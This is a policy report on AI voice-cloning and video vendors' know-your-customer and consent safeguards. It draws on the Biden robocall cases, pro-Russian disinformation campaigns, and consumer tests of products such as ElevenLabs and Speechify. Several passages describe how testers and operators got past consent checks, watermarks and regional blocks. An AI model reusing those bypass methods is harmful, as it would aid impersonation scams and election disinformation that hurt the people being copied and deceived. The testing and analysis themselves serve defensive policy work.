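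On 13 June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer on every count. Prosecutors had charged him with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. Several county cases were combined into one trial in Belknap County, where Kramer admitted ordering the calls and said he had wanted to warn the country about AI (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). According to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025), the defence argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the party had not sanctioned the primary, which made it only a straw poll. The defence also argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate. The jury's reasons are not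 public, but the arguments it heard concerned gaps in election law, since nobody disputed that the voice was fake.

The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organisation, and three voters had sued Kramer and the three phone companies in March 2024. Kramer ignored the case. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that his acquittal did not protect him because the civil claims rested on different statutes and needed a lower standard of proof. In November 2025 the court entered judgment against him and barred him from making similar robocalls nationwide. Each voter won $500 under the federal robocall law and $2,000 under two state laws, and the court tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly.

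The judgment is a weaker precedent against AI in elections than the League of Women Voters suggested when it called it "critical". Because Kramer failed to appear, he conceded the facts in the complaint, and no court weighed the evidence. The magistrate judge also assumed without deciding that private citizens may sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act. Kramer said he would not pay this judgment either, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

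### Lingo Telecom's know-your-customer terms

American phone companies digitally sign calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, so that companies further along the route can judge whether the displayed number is genuine. An A signature, the highest of three grades, means the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. A B signature means it knows the customer but has not verified the number, and a C signature means it has no relationship with the caller. Lingo gave A signatures to 3,978 calls that displayed someone else's number.

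The FCC's *Order* (2024), which contains the settlement, describes how this happened. Life had certified to Lingo that it would identify its own customers and verify their numbers. Lingo had researched Life in the past and had had it as a customer for 16 years, but did nothing more to find out whether the people using Life's lines had a right to the number. It took Life's word about Life's customers, much as ElevenLabs accepts a customer's statement that the person being cloned has agreed.

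The FCC first proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo, and its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) cited a failure to use reasonable know-your-customer procedures. In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million and a three-year compliance plan. Before selling the type of internet phone line that Life had used, Lingo must now obtain a business customer's legal name, physical address, tax number, line of business and proof of good standing no more than six months old, most of it backed by documents. It must also confirm that the person placing the order is authorized to act for the business, and that no court or agency has found that the customer broke robocall rules. It may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency as payment for carrying calls.

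Most items on this list establish that a business exists, and Life's existence was not in doubt. The technical term that bears directly on the New Hampshire calls allows Lingo to give an A signature only to numbers it issued itself. Under that rule, Kramer's calls could not have received an A, although they could still have gone out with a lower grade.

The only company that the affair left with a duty to identify its customers was a phone company. Every law that the FCC, the prosecutors and the League used applies to making a call, disguising who made it or deterring voters. ElevenLabs had done none of these, and it appears in the FCC's account only as the maker of the software. To hold ElevenLabs liable, an agency or plaintiff would have had to argue that it supplied the tool carelessly, and none is known to have tried.

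### ElevenLabs' safeguards, 2023 to 2026

ElevenLabs had known for a year that people would misuse its software to clone public figures' voices. In early 2023, soon after it released a public test version, users of the message board 4chan posted clips in which a voice like the actress Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf* and one like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about a congresswoman. According to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*, the company then considered asking for payment details, asking for full identification, or checking every cloning request by hand.

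By January 2024, ElevenLabs required anyone who wanted to clone a voice to pay by credit card. This confirmed that the card worked and gave the company something to trace afterwards, but it did not establish whose voice the customer was uploading. ElevenLabs had also released a classifier in 2023, which checks finished audio, not customers.

ElevenLabs had few moderators at the time of the robocall. Chief executive Mati Staniszewski said that five of his 40 employees worked on moderation. The service had produced more than 100 years of audio in twelve months, and five people listening day and night would have heard less than a twentieth of it. The rules forbade impersonation without permission but allowed clones of politicians for obvious parody, so a Biden clone was not in itself a violation.

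For the 2024 elections, ElevenLabs began blocking clones of candidates' voices, starting with the United States and Britain, according to a summary by Plushcap. The block compares each uploaded voice with a list of protected people. It is unclear whether the block was running on 20 January, but if it was, it failed. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* also describes a classifier that looks for political content, outside analysts who watch for election interference, and channels for sharing information with governments. Staff could remove a voice, put a user on probation, ban the user or report the case to the authorities.

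Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* lists the safeguards that ElevenLabs described in March 2025 to the magazine Consumer Reports, which had tested six cloning services. The block had become "No-Go Voice" technology covering hundreds of public figures. The company was also adding signed provenance metadata to its audio, which does not help verify who the customer is. It mentioned customer screening too, which can range from a payment check to a passport scan.

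The fourth item was a voice CAPTCHA, in which the customer reads a prompt aloud to match the uploaded samples. This is the only safeguard that tests whether the copied person is present. ElevenLabs' *Verify PVC verification captcha* documents it as a step in making a professional clone. A customer who fails can try again after 24 hours, and ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* adds that support staff can clear the failed attempts if everything looks correct. That helps someone with a bad microphone, but an impostor might also get another try by persuading support staff.

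The current ElevenLabs usage policy treats even failed attempts to break the rules as violations. It allows the company to demand prior approval for risky uses, and it requires written approval for any government body and anyone who wants to supply one. This last rule depends on who will benefit as well as who holds the account, which was not true of any earlier safeguard. It fits the kind of customer who used Synthesia's avatars on behalf of a junta. It probably doesn't cover a consultant working for a candidate, because a campaign is not a public authority.

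Penalties seem to have become more flexible. In what appears to be an older version of its safety page, ElevenLabs says it permanently bans users who violate its policies. In the current version, it reserves bans for "persistent or serious violators" and says it refers criminal activity to the police. ElevenLabs has said little about how often these measures work. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company in April 2026 for the success rate of the no-go block.

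### What would have stopped Carpenter

Requiring payment did not stop Carpenter, because he paid. An identity check would not have stopped him either. He was using his own account and believed the job was legitimate, so he had no reason to fear showing a driving licence, and when it went wrong he gave his name to two news organisations. Proof of address, which Lingo must now collect from its customers, might have stopped him because he had no fixed home. But that would have been luck, since his lack of a fixed home was irrelevant to the misuse, and the same requirement would have shut out every other traveller.

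The self-attestation would have failed less obviously, because Carpenter said he thought the campaigns had approved the recordings and so could have ticked the box in good faith. If asked about his purpose, he might have answered honestly that he was making a campaign call for Biden. That answer would have helped only if the company had followed up by asking for a letter from the campaign, which is roughly what Lingo must now ask of anyone who places an order in a company's name. Kramer could have forged a letter, but he would have had to deceive Carpenter as well as the voters, or tell him the plan.

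Two of the later safeguards could have prevented the recording. A working no-go list would have blocked a clone of the sitting president's voice, and a voice CAPTCHA would have required Biden to read out a prompt. But Carpenter finished within minutes, and a professional clone takes hours of processing, so he almost certainly used the instant tool, which still has no CAPTCHA. The no-go list protects a few hundred famous people. It would not include the school principal whose athletic director cloned his voice, and only a consent check on instant clones would have helped him.

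It is harder to judge whether script screening would have stopped the call. The text named Donald Trump and both parties, so a political classifier would probably have flagged it. A reviewer would then have had to decide whether to refuse a message urging Democrats to skip an unsanctioned primary, and the acquittal suggests that reasonable people might disagree. The decision would have been easy only if the reviewer had considered the script and the voice together, because the message was plainly neither a parody nor recorded by Biden.

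Metadata, the classifier, the ban and a report to the police could have helped only after the audio existed. Monitoring past activity is the only after-the-fact measure that might have worked in time. If Carpenter made the Graham imitations on the same account, ElevenLabs had a chance to notice him cloning a senator before he cloned the president.

A refusal by ElevenLabs would also have worked only if other vendors had refused Carpenter. He had the script before nine on Saturday morning and Kramer did not need the recording until Sunday evening, so he had time to try other services. When Consumer Reports tested cloning services the following year, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, like ElevenLabs, only required users to tick a box.

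## Pro-Russian video campaigns since 2024

Records and interviews eventually identified everyone involved in the Biden robocall case. Researchers who track pro-Russian propaganda usually have only the finished video, and must infer from its picture and sound which company's software made it. In the campaigns described below, they identified a supplier of synthetic voices only once.

### Operation Undercut

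The US government has sanctioned the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, and accuses it of running Doppelgänger, a campaign that spreads propaganda through fake copies of news websites. Recorded Future's *“Operation Undercut” Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA’s Influence Operations* (2024) attributes a second campaign, active since at least December 2023, to the agency. Leaked agency files contain cartoons in the same style as those in the second campaign, whose accounts posted during Russian office hours and stopped on Orthodox Christmas and Victory Day.

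More than 500 accounts posted short videos and images on several platforms, including the humour site 9gag. They typically quoted real articles from Western outlets out of context. A sample of 400 accounts contained 1,190 videos but only 233 different transcripts. Synthetic voices read many of the transcripts, in Russian, English, German, Polish, French and Turkish. In the few English videos with human narrators, the speakers had noticeable Russian accents, so the operators probably used synthetic voices to get native-sounding narrators in each language.

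Recorded Future names ElevenLabs as one of several commercial services that the campaign used, calling this "very likely" in its key findings and "likely" in the detailed discussion. Under the American intelligence standard that the company follows, these terms mean 80–95% and 55–80% respectively. Ukrainska Pravda's headline, *Russia uses ElevenLabs' AI-generated voices to undermine Western support for Ukraine* (2024), omits the hedge. According to the trade site AIChief, the researchers submitted clips to ElevenLabs' public classifier, which matched them, and ElevenLabs did not respond to requests for comment.

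A match on ElevenLabs' own classifier is fairly good evidence that its software generated the audio. The classifier had failed on the Biden robocall, but that was a recording of a phone call and these were ordinary video files. It recognises only ElevenLabs' output, which may be why the other services have not been identified. It also does not identify the customer, and ElevenLabs has not said whether it found or closed any accounts.

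Recorded Future describes voiceovers rather than clones of particular people, so there was probably no one whose consent the vendor could have checked. The scripts read like ordinary news narration and often quoted a real newspaper, so a script filter might not have flagged them. The vendor's best chance of detecting the campaign was to monitor the account over time and notice that it was producing hostile stories about Ukraine in six languages.

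### Operation Overload

Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka or Storm-1679, makes fake reports that imitate real news organisations. It then emails journalists and fact-checkers asking them to investigate the fakes, because even a debunking puts the story in front of new readers. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, written with the London nonprofit Reset Tech, counts more than 700 such emails since September 2024 and over 180 impersonated people and institutions.

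*A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* (Gilbert) reports that Reset Tech and CheckFirst found 230 separate items, including videos, pictures and fake websites, from July 2023 to June 2024, and 587 from September 2024 to May 2025. The monthly average rose from about 19 to about 73, and the number of videos rose from 150 to 367. Reset Tech and CheckFirst attribute the increase to free or cheap consumer AI tools, and most of the newer items involved AI. Some of the increase could come from researchers having learned where to look, but probably not all of it.

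Many of the videos used voice clones. *Stolen voices* (2025), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, examined 135 items posted on X in the first three months of 2025. In roughly 40% of the videos, the makers had added synthetic speech to what looked like real footage of an academic, reporter or police officer. They copied academics about four times as often as anyone else. In one case, they took a video of Isabelle Bourdon, a senior lecturer at the University of Montpellier, discussing a prize and made her appear to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right AfD.

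Few people know the face of an expert like Bourdon, so only a live consent check would have protected her, as with the cloned school principal. But ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) found that the operation changed its method in the next quarter. The share of posts impersonating individuals fell by 30 percentage points to 7%, while 70% impersonated media outlets. A fake BBC report needs a logo and any fluent narrator, so a consent check would have blocked much of the winter's output but little of the spring's. ISD thinks the operators made the change to work faster, not because a vendor had stopped them.

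Nobody has named the vendor of the cloned voices. The only tool that Reset Tech and CheckFirst could identify was Flux, a still-image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. The image-analysis service SightEngine rated it 99% likely that Flux had made several pictures, some of which were presented as showing Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris. The researchers then produced close imitations with Flux, using prompts such as "angry Muslim men". A spokesperson for Black Forest Labs told Gilbert that its safeguards included provenance metadata that lets platforms identify AI images, but Aleksandra Atanasova of Reset Tech said the images she and her colleagues reviewed contained no metadata. Black Forest Labs also publishes versions of Flux as open-weight models, so the operators may not have been customers of any vendor.

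The operators' identity is also in dispute. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024) says new evidence confirms that they work from Russia. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, analysed 43 of the operation's fakes around the 2026 Winter Olympics and is more cautious, saying that almost nothing is certain about who runs it (Bulin, *BBC*). A vendor that wanted to refuse Operation Overload as a customer would not know which names to reject.

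### Moldova and the weeping soldiers

Moldova is a former Soviet republic whose president, Maia Sandu, wants it to join the European Union. It held a parliamentary election in September 2025. Operation Overload barely mentioned the country early that year, but over a quarter of the operation's posts that ISD collected from April to June attacked it. Euronews (2025) debunked several videos that carried its logo and graphics. EDMO, a European fact-checking network, described dozens of TikTok accounts that published almost nothing except AI-generated video.

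One clip from this period, a music video mocking Sandu, has been linked to a named vendor. The Insider's *Kremlin bot network Matryoshka spreads first fake video made with Luma AI* attributes the visuals to the American company Luma, based on an analysis by the detection service Hive Moderation. The same analysis found that a human had probably recorded the soundtrack. The article includes no reply from Luma. Undercut accounts also posted cartoons and AI-enhanced videos, which Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), both of Graphika, describe in *Cheap Tricks* without naming a vendor. Unlike the Wolf News videos, these did not show a face that could be looked up in a vendor's catalogue.

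The campaign continued after the election. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) found at least 25 accounts posting invented scenes of angry crowds and calling for street protests on 25 March 2026. Local influencers shared the calls with their followers. Most of the protest videos carried no AI label, and DFRLab does not name any tool used to make them.

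In November 2025, dozens of clips began to circulate in which Ukrainian soldiers wept, surrendered or begged not to go to the front. GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), an investigation by the news agency AFP, found that most seemed to come from Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, because some still showed its logo. OpenAI had not officially launched Sora 2 in Europe, but many users there reached it through technical workarounds. OpenAI told AFP that it had investigated but gave no details. At least one soldier had the face of an exiled Russian YouTuber, Alexei Gubanov, who publicly denied any involvement.

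Few of these videos reached a large audience:

| Videos | Audience | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Undercut, 2024 | Very little engagement, per Recorded Future | 9gag users recognised accounts as fake |
| Overload on X, early 2025 | One video with 4.2 million views, little for the rest, per ISD | Bots supplied most likes and shares |
| Overload on TikTok, May 2025 | 3 million views across 13 accounts, per Gilbert | ISD later saw accounts with more likes than views |
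| Moldova protests, 2026 | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of views per video, per DFRLab | No protest took place |
| Weeping soldiers, 2025 | Several million views for some accounts, per GADMO | Some makers may only have wanted advertising income |

The video with 4.2 million views claimed that the American aid agency USAID had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine. It spread after a well-known conspiracy account shared it. As with House of News, the audience came from those who shared the video. The operation's large output still matters because each video is another chance for such an account to share one.

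### Why researchers can rarely name the vendor

The vendor's visible mark is the easiest clue to remove. AFP found videos of soldiers with the Sora logo covered by a block of text or erased with a free online tool. It also found Russian-language tutorials explaining how to do this. Invisible marks survive more editing, but not all. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reports that Reuters tested Meta's detector on 40 images from Meta's own generator. The detector missed 22 after Reuters cropped the images to between a third and a half of their original size.

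The makers also combine tools, so a single video may contain a script from one company's chatbot, a voice from a second, generated footage from a third and real footage taken from YouTube. The Luma finding covers only the pictures in the Sandu clip, and the ElevenLabs finding covers only some of Undercut's narrators. Even a correctly identified vendor may therefore have seen nothing objectionable in its own part.

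When a clip has no identifying mark, researchers turn to detection software, which gives probabilities that are easy to misread. For example, a detector might recognise 90% of one vendor's clips and wrongly attribute 2% of all other synthetic clips to that vendor. If the vendor made 100 of every 1,000 synthetic clips online, the detector would flag 90 correctly and 18 by mistake, so five flags in six would be right. If the vendor made only 10 of every 1,000, there would be 9 correct flags and about 20 mistakes, so two flags in three would be wrong. Researchers seldom know the vendor's share or the detector's error rates on the kind of file they have. SightEngine's 99% is a score for particular images and provides neither figure. A detector can also attribute clips only to the generators it covers, and may attribute a new generator's output to the most similar one.

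A law that punished vendors for careless supply would be hard to enforce, because a regulator starting from the video would often be unable to prove which vendor to pursue. A duty to keep customer records avoids this problem.

### Customers who come back or go elsewhere

In October 2024, OpenAI exposed Stop News, a covert campaign that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes the operators' return to ChatGPT the following year. The activity came from Russia and looked like the work of a marketing company, since the operators also used the same accounts to write advertisements for unlicensed gambling. OpenAI banned these accounts too.

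The operators pasted a long Russian text into ChatGPT, which turned it into a short news script and translated the script into French. They turned to other companies for the visuals, though OpenAI could not confirm which services they used. The videos, posted on YouTube and TikTok, showed a synthetic newsreader praising Russia. For the most elaborate ones, the operators split the script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to write a prompt for each, apparently for another company's video model. The YouTube channel collected some 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared them further.

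Critics of vetting can argue from this that when a vendor turns away a propagandist, the propagandist signs up with a competitor and the public sees the same video. They can add that the more carefully a vendor vets, the more business it loses to careless vendors.

The case supports only part of that argument. ChatGPT is not an avatar service, so the operators may have gone elsewhere for a newsreader even if OpenAI had not banned them. The clearer failure is that banned users returned to OpenAI, which an identity check, unlike an email check, could have made harder. The operators also did not replace everything they lost. OpenAI found that they now generated few images with its models, and it quotes the French agency VIGINUM's assessment that the campaign's use of AI images "has fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. Many other companies offered image generators,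 so if bans only moved the work to other services, the images should have kept appearing. The operators may, however, have decided that video worked better.

Hanhijärvi (2026) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* that Russia-linked operators use tools from the open market because they cannot devote significant resources to building their own. If every major vendor made the same checks, these operators would have fewer choices. The risk that refused customers will move to another vendor is therefore a better argument against voluntary vetting than against a common legal duty. The duty would still not cover open-weight models or vendors in countries that ignore it. Hanhijärvi also thinks cooperation with China could improve Russia's AI capabilities.

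Campaigns can also use real people instead of software, as later happened in Venezuela. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* (2026) describes a Russian network whose videos feature actors posing as whistle-blowers. But actors must be paid and can talk to journalists afterwards, and an operation that produces 73 items a month could hardly hire one for each.

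### Front organisations and borrowed names

OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a group that got around this with VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, and told ChatGPT to remove any hint that the writer was Russian. The group wrote posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community with a street address in Israel and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. Its social media posts reached few people, though related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The group used ChatGPT for text and logos, but a customer could hide its origin in the same way to order avatars.

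An identity document would defeat the VPN, which hides a location but does not supply a foreign passport. It would do less against the institute, because a vendor that checked for a website, an address and a list of staff would have found all three. A handful of real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute at conferences, and one of them might have been able to open an account under a genuine name. OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the users in Russia. Only a closer look would have exposed the institute as a front. OpenAI sampled 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies, and the institute's migration expert was really an Australian professor of food chemistry.

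Operators can also rent or buy an identity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scheme for winning remote jobs under invented personas, in which apparent contractors asked the core operators about payment. VIGINUM found that Operation Overload seemed to buy its X accounts from a reseller. Resellers could sell verified vendor accounts the same way, and a propagandist would need only a few. Undercut ran over 500 social media accounts, but a single customer could have voiced all 233 of its scripts. A marketing agency, like the marketing specialist suspected of making the House of News videos, could sign up under its real name.

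An identity check, like other vetting, would mainly hinder cheaper operations and amateurs. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) attributes a recent wave of altered battlefield footage to an apparently grassroots effort by Russian military bloggers. These bloggers may have no front company to conceal their identities.

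The stronger argument for identity checks is that they leave evidence. Even if a customer borrows someone else's name, investigators can question that person. In the robocall investigation, Paul Carpenter had not planned the call, but he knew who had. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), found that one in four of the 540 incidents of foreign manipulation it recorded in 2025 involved AI tools. It wants governments to use sanctions and law enforcement against the intermediaries and service providers behind such campaigns, and governments can only sanction those they can identify. Recorded Future judges that exposure has already harmed the Social Design Agency by forcing it to move its infrastructure and by revealing which foreign companies helped it.

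Vendors would have to share the information they hold, but they could do so privately. Overload's operators seek press coverage, and ISD advises researchers to publicise the operation only when it finds a real audience or changes its tactics. A vendor can give investigators a lead by handing them a customer's records without publicising the operation.

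## Speechify and others: tests of consent and identity checks

A vendor can give investigators only the records it has collected. Since 2024, journalists and campaign groups have tested how much voice cloning vendors ask of new customers and whether they check that the person being copied has agreed. Speechify did badly in all three tests that included it. In September 2026 it made a real consent check compulsory for customers who clone voices through its API.

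### Two tests in 2024

Four months after the Biden robocall, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-American nonprofit, tested whether ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Descript, Invideo AI and Veed would generate false statements in politicians' voices. Researchers tried to clone eight politicians' voices with each tool and gave every clone the same five sentences to read, which made 40 attempts per tool. The tools produced the statements in 193 of 240 attempts, or about 80%, according to the Center's report, *Leading AI voice-cloning tools ‘easily manipulated’ to produce convincing election disinformation* (2024).

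Results varied widely around the average. ElevenLabs blocked the voices of Biden, Trump, Kamala Harris and the British party leaders Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer. But it let the researchers clone the voices of Emmanuel Macron and two European commissioners, and Global News reports that it produced 14 convincing clips of them out of a possible 15. ElevenLabs had started its block with American and British candidates, so the result shows that the block worked only for the people on the list.

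According to Michigan Public's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024), every clip that the researchers heard from Speechify and PlayHT sounded plausible. If that covers all 80 attempts, the other three tools, Descript, Invideo AI and Veed, produced 99 convincing clips out of 120. Yet those three had a safeguard that Speechify and PlayHT lacked. They accepted only a recording of a set statement, which ruled out speeches taken from the internet. The researchers got past this by using the tools without that rule.

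This makes careless vendors a bigger problem than the Russian campaigns suggested. A customer refused by one vendor can go to a less careful one, and can also come back with material that defeats the first vendor's check. Callum Hood, the center's head of research, told NPR that a few vulnerable tools make all of them more vulnerable. A good consent check therefore protects a vendor less when its competitors have none, which strengthens the case for a common legal duty.

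The center's researchers themselves judged which clips were convincing. Hours of clean audio exist for every politician they chose, and an impostor copying a private person would have less audio to use. ElevenLabs told NPR that it blocked the voices of public figures at high risk of misuse and had further work to do. The other five companies did not respond in time for publication.

A month later, Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* surveyed eight cloning tools. Most made little or no effort to ensure that the voices belonged to consenting adults. Most later discussion leaves out the age requirement, even though a child can read a consent statement aloud.

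### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025 the American nonprofit Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse*, for which its staff tried to clone a private person's voice with six products, using publicly available audio of a colleague. Justin Brookman, its director of technology policy, described the test to a Senate subcommittee in May. In Brookman (2025), *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, he says the researchers easily made a clone with four of the six.

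The products differed in two ways:

| Vendor | Evidence that the speaker agreed | What the customer had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Speechify | Ticked box or similar self-attestation | Name or email address, or both |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar self-attestation | Name or email address, or both |
| Lovo | Ticked box or similar self-attestation | Name or email address, or both |
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar self-attestation | More, including a $5 payment |
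| Descript | Recording of a specific phrase | Name or email address, or both |
| Resemble AI | Phrase recorded in real time | More than a name or email address |

Four products relied on self-attestation of consent, and four let customers in with only a name or email address. Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo did both. Descript, the other product that required only a name or email address, asked for evidence of consent. ElevenLabs had a payment to trace but relied on the customer's own statement that the speaker had consented.

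Some press reports give a worse result. NBC Miami, for example, says the safeguards on five of the six products were easy to bypass. The fifth is presumably Descript, because IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that Consumer Reports thought another company's tool could defeat Descript's recorded statement. The investigators also got round Resemble AI's check, but the resulting clone was not a "compelling" impersonation. A check that makes the clone less convincing is still useful, because scams that impersonate a relative depend on the voice sounding right.

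Consumer Reports chose free or cheap products that represented a range of practices, so its result of four out of six can't be used to estimate the share of careless products on the market. It also used one employee's voice. A single success shows that a product will clone someone without permission, but not how often an impostor would succeed.

Claburn reports in the technology site The Register that several of the companies defended their practices when Consumer Reports wrote to them in November 2024. ElevenLabs sent the list of safeguards that included its no-go voices. Grace Gedye, who wrote the study, noted that PlayHT and Speechify had both suggested using their voice tools for pranks. She thought some of the products might break existing consumer protection law. Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) asked regulators to investigate the apps and to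 finish a federal rule against impersonating individuals.

Consumer Reports had asked the public a year earlier about calls that imitated someone they knew. A man who had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence said he fell for a call from someone he thought was his nephew. A grandparent in New York went to the bank for $5,000 and didn't believe the teller who said it was a scam. Nobody traced these voices to a tool, and some may have belonged to human impostors, since fraudsters posed as distressed grandchildren long before AI could. Americans reported more than 850,000 impostor scams in 2023, and Claburn notes that an unknown but presumably small share involved voice cloning.

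### The checks that Consumer Reports proposes

Consumer Reports recommended seven measures, two of which are checks on the customer. It said vendors should confirm that the speaker consents, for instance by requiring audio of a unique script, and should collect the customer's name, email address and credit card information. Brookman calls collecting these details a basic know-your-customer practice that makes it possible to trace fraudulent audio to a user. In letters published by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Maggie Hassan quotes Consumer Reports as saying that vendors should take these steps, among others, "at a bare minimum".

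The card requirement would change nothing for customers who already pay, and would mainly end anonymous cloning on free plans and trials. It would fall short of the banking standard and would not have prevented the Biden recording, which a paying customer made.

Tracing a customer requires a recording of the audio. Investigators had recordings of the Biden call because it reached thousands of phones. A grandmother who gets one call from her "grandson" usually has only her memory of it, which no vendor can match to an account. This also weakens two other proposals, that vendors should watermark their audio and offer a tool that detects it. Those measures are more useful for clips on social media, where anyone can check the file.

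The other three measures work before the audio exists. Vendors should block clones of influential people, as ElevenLabs does. They should also flag phrases common in scams, which Consumer Reports calls semantic guardrails. A filter like this could catch a full script about bail money and a wire transfer, but it has no script to check when a fraudster talks into a microphone and the software converts the voice live. Hassan's letters cite September 2025 research by the security company NCC Group, which found that people with limited skills and money could already get the tools for live voice conversion.

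The last proposal is the most demanding. Consumer Reports suggests only that vendors "consider" supervising the cloning themselves instead of offering a do-it-yourself product. They might also limit access to the finished voice and settle by contract who is liable for misuse. With supervision, staff could ask why a customer wants a particular person's voice, which the checkboxes don't cover. It would also end the business of cloning a voice in a minute for a few dollars.

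Gedye accepted that free open source software complicates this, but still thought it worthwhile to push American companies to do better. Visar Berisha of Arizona State University expected less. He told IT Brew that the burden would probably fall on individual consumers, because he doubted that governments were willing to change policy.

### Senator Hassan's letters

Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, represents New Hampshire, where voters received the Biden robocall and three families lost about $20,000 to a man who took part in a grandparent scam. On 16 April 2026 she wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed. The letters to ElevenLabs and Lovo each contain ten numbered questions, which are nearly identical:

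- **Scams:** whether the company looks for scam phrases and for voices posing as bank or government officials, how many users it has banned, how it keeps them from returning, and when it tells the police.
- **Consent:** how it verifies that the speaker agreed, whether it requires live recordings, and how many forbidden clones it detected before and after a customer had made them.
- **Protected voices:** how it guards public figures and children.
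- **Output:** whether it marks its audio and offers a tool to recognise it.
- **Purpose and liability:** whether customers must explain why they want a clone, and who is liable under the contract if they misuse it.

None of the ten questions covers identity verification, although the letters cite Consumer Reports' finding that most vendors did little to find out who their customers were. The closest is about banned users returning, since a vendor that knows only an email address would struggle to recognise them. Even so, a company could answer all ten in full without disclosing whether it knows who its customers are.

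The request for counts before and after cloning would produce the most useful new evidence, if readers treated the numbers carefully. A vendor that reported stopping 900 forbidden clones and discovering another 100 later could advertise a 90% success rate, but the true rate would be lower if other clones went unnoticed. Outside tests like Consumer Reports' can find cases that the vendor's own count misses.

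The letters also cover synthetic voices that don't copy a real person. ElevenLabs advertised hundreds of "flirty" voices, Lovo offered "flirty" and "intimate" styles, and Speechify's website gave advice on describing breathy or husky voices. Hassan worries that criminals will use them in romance scams, where the victim has never heard the supposed lover speak. Consent checks don't help here, as with Synthesia's stock avatars. The vendor would have to rely on what it knew about the customer and the text the customer entered.

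As a member of the minority party, Hassan can ask for this information but cannot by herself compel a company to provide it. Regulators with investigative powers could demand the same answers. Three months later, another group asked them to examine one of the four companies.

### The complaint against Speechify

On 27 July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an association of consumer groups, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. The federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026) sets out the case in detail. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, had helped prepare the case. They opened accounts on the free and paid versions of Speechify's reading app and on Speechify Studio, its product for making voiceovers.

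Both products needed only an email address at sign-up. Studio asked users to read out a script before cloning a voice, but it accepted a recording of different words that the testers played. The user then filled in a name and ticked a box claiming the right to upload the voice. The testers cloned one private person and one public figure this way. Speechify also produced every script they tried that was based on a known scam, including an unpaid parcel fee, a boss who wanted gift cards and a grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail. The testers also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the New Hampshire robocall.

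The federation argues that opening accounts without an identity check is an unfair practice under federal law. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The federation's case is strongest on the second test. People whose voices are cloned may never have heard of Speechify, and they can't stop a stranger from opening an account there. The evidence of injury is less direct. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, but that total includes every technique from text messages to human callers, and the complaint doesn't trace any actual fraud to Speechify. It relies on what the testers managed to do and on Speechify's own terms, in which the company says it does not systematically review what users submit.

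On the third test, the federation says that identity checks are widely available and affordable, citing a price guide from ComplyCube, a company that sells them. The federation's examples range from confirming an email address to submitting an identity document. If regulators accepted email confirmation, Speechify could comply without knowing who its customers were. If they required an identity document for every account, people with dyslexia would have to submit one to have a web page read aloud. Requiring documents only from customers who clone voices would avoid most of that burden, but the complaint is about account creation in general.

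The claim that customers leave no trail to a real person is also somewhat at odds with the complaint's own description of Speechify's pricing. According to the complaint, voice cloning is available only with paid Studio plans, which start at $19 a month and are billed annually. Anyone who paid in the usual way would have left a payment record, so Speechify had at least part of what Consumer Reports recommends. The federation replies that its testers got around the paywalls, and that a voice cloned in Studio also worked in the free app. The lack of a trail is most plausible for people on free trials, who could use ready-made voices without paying.

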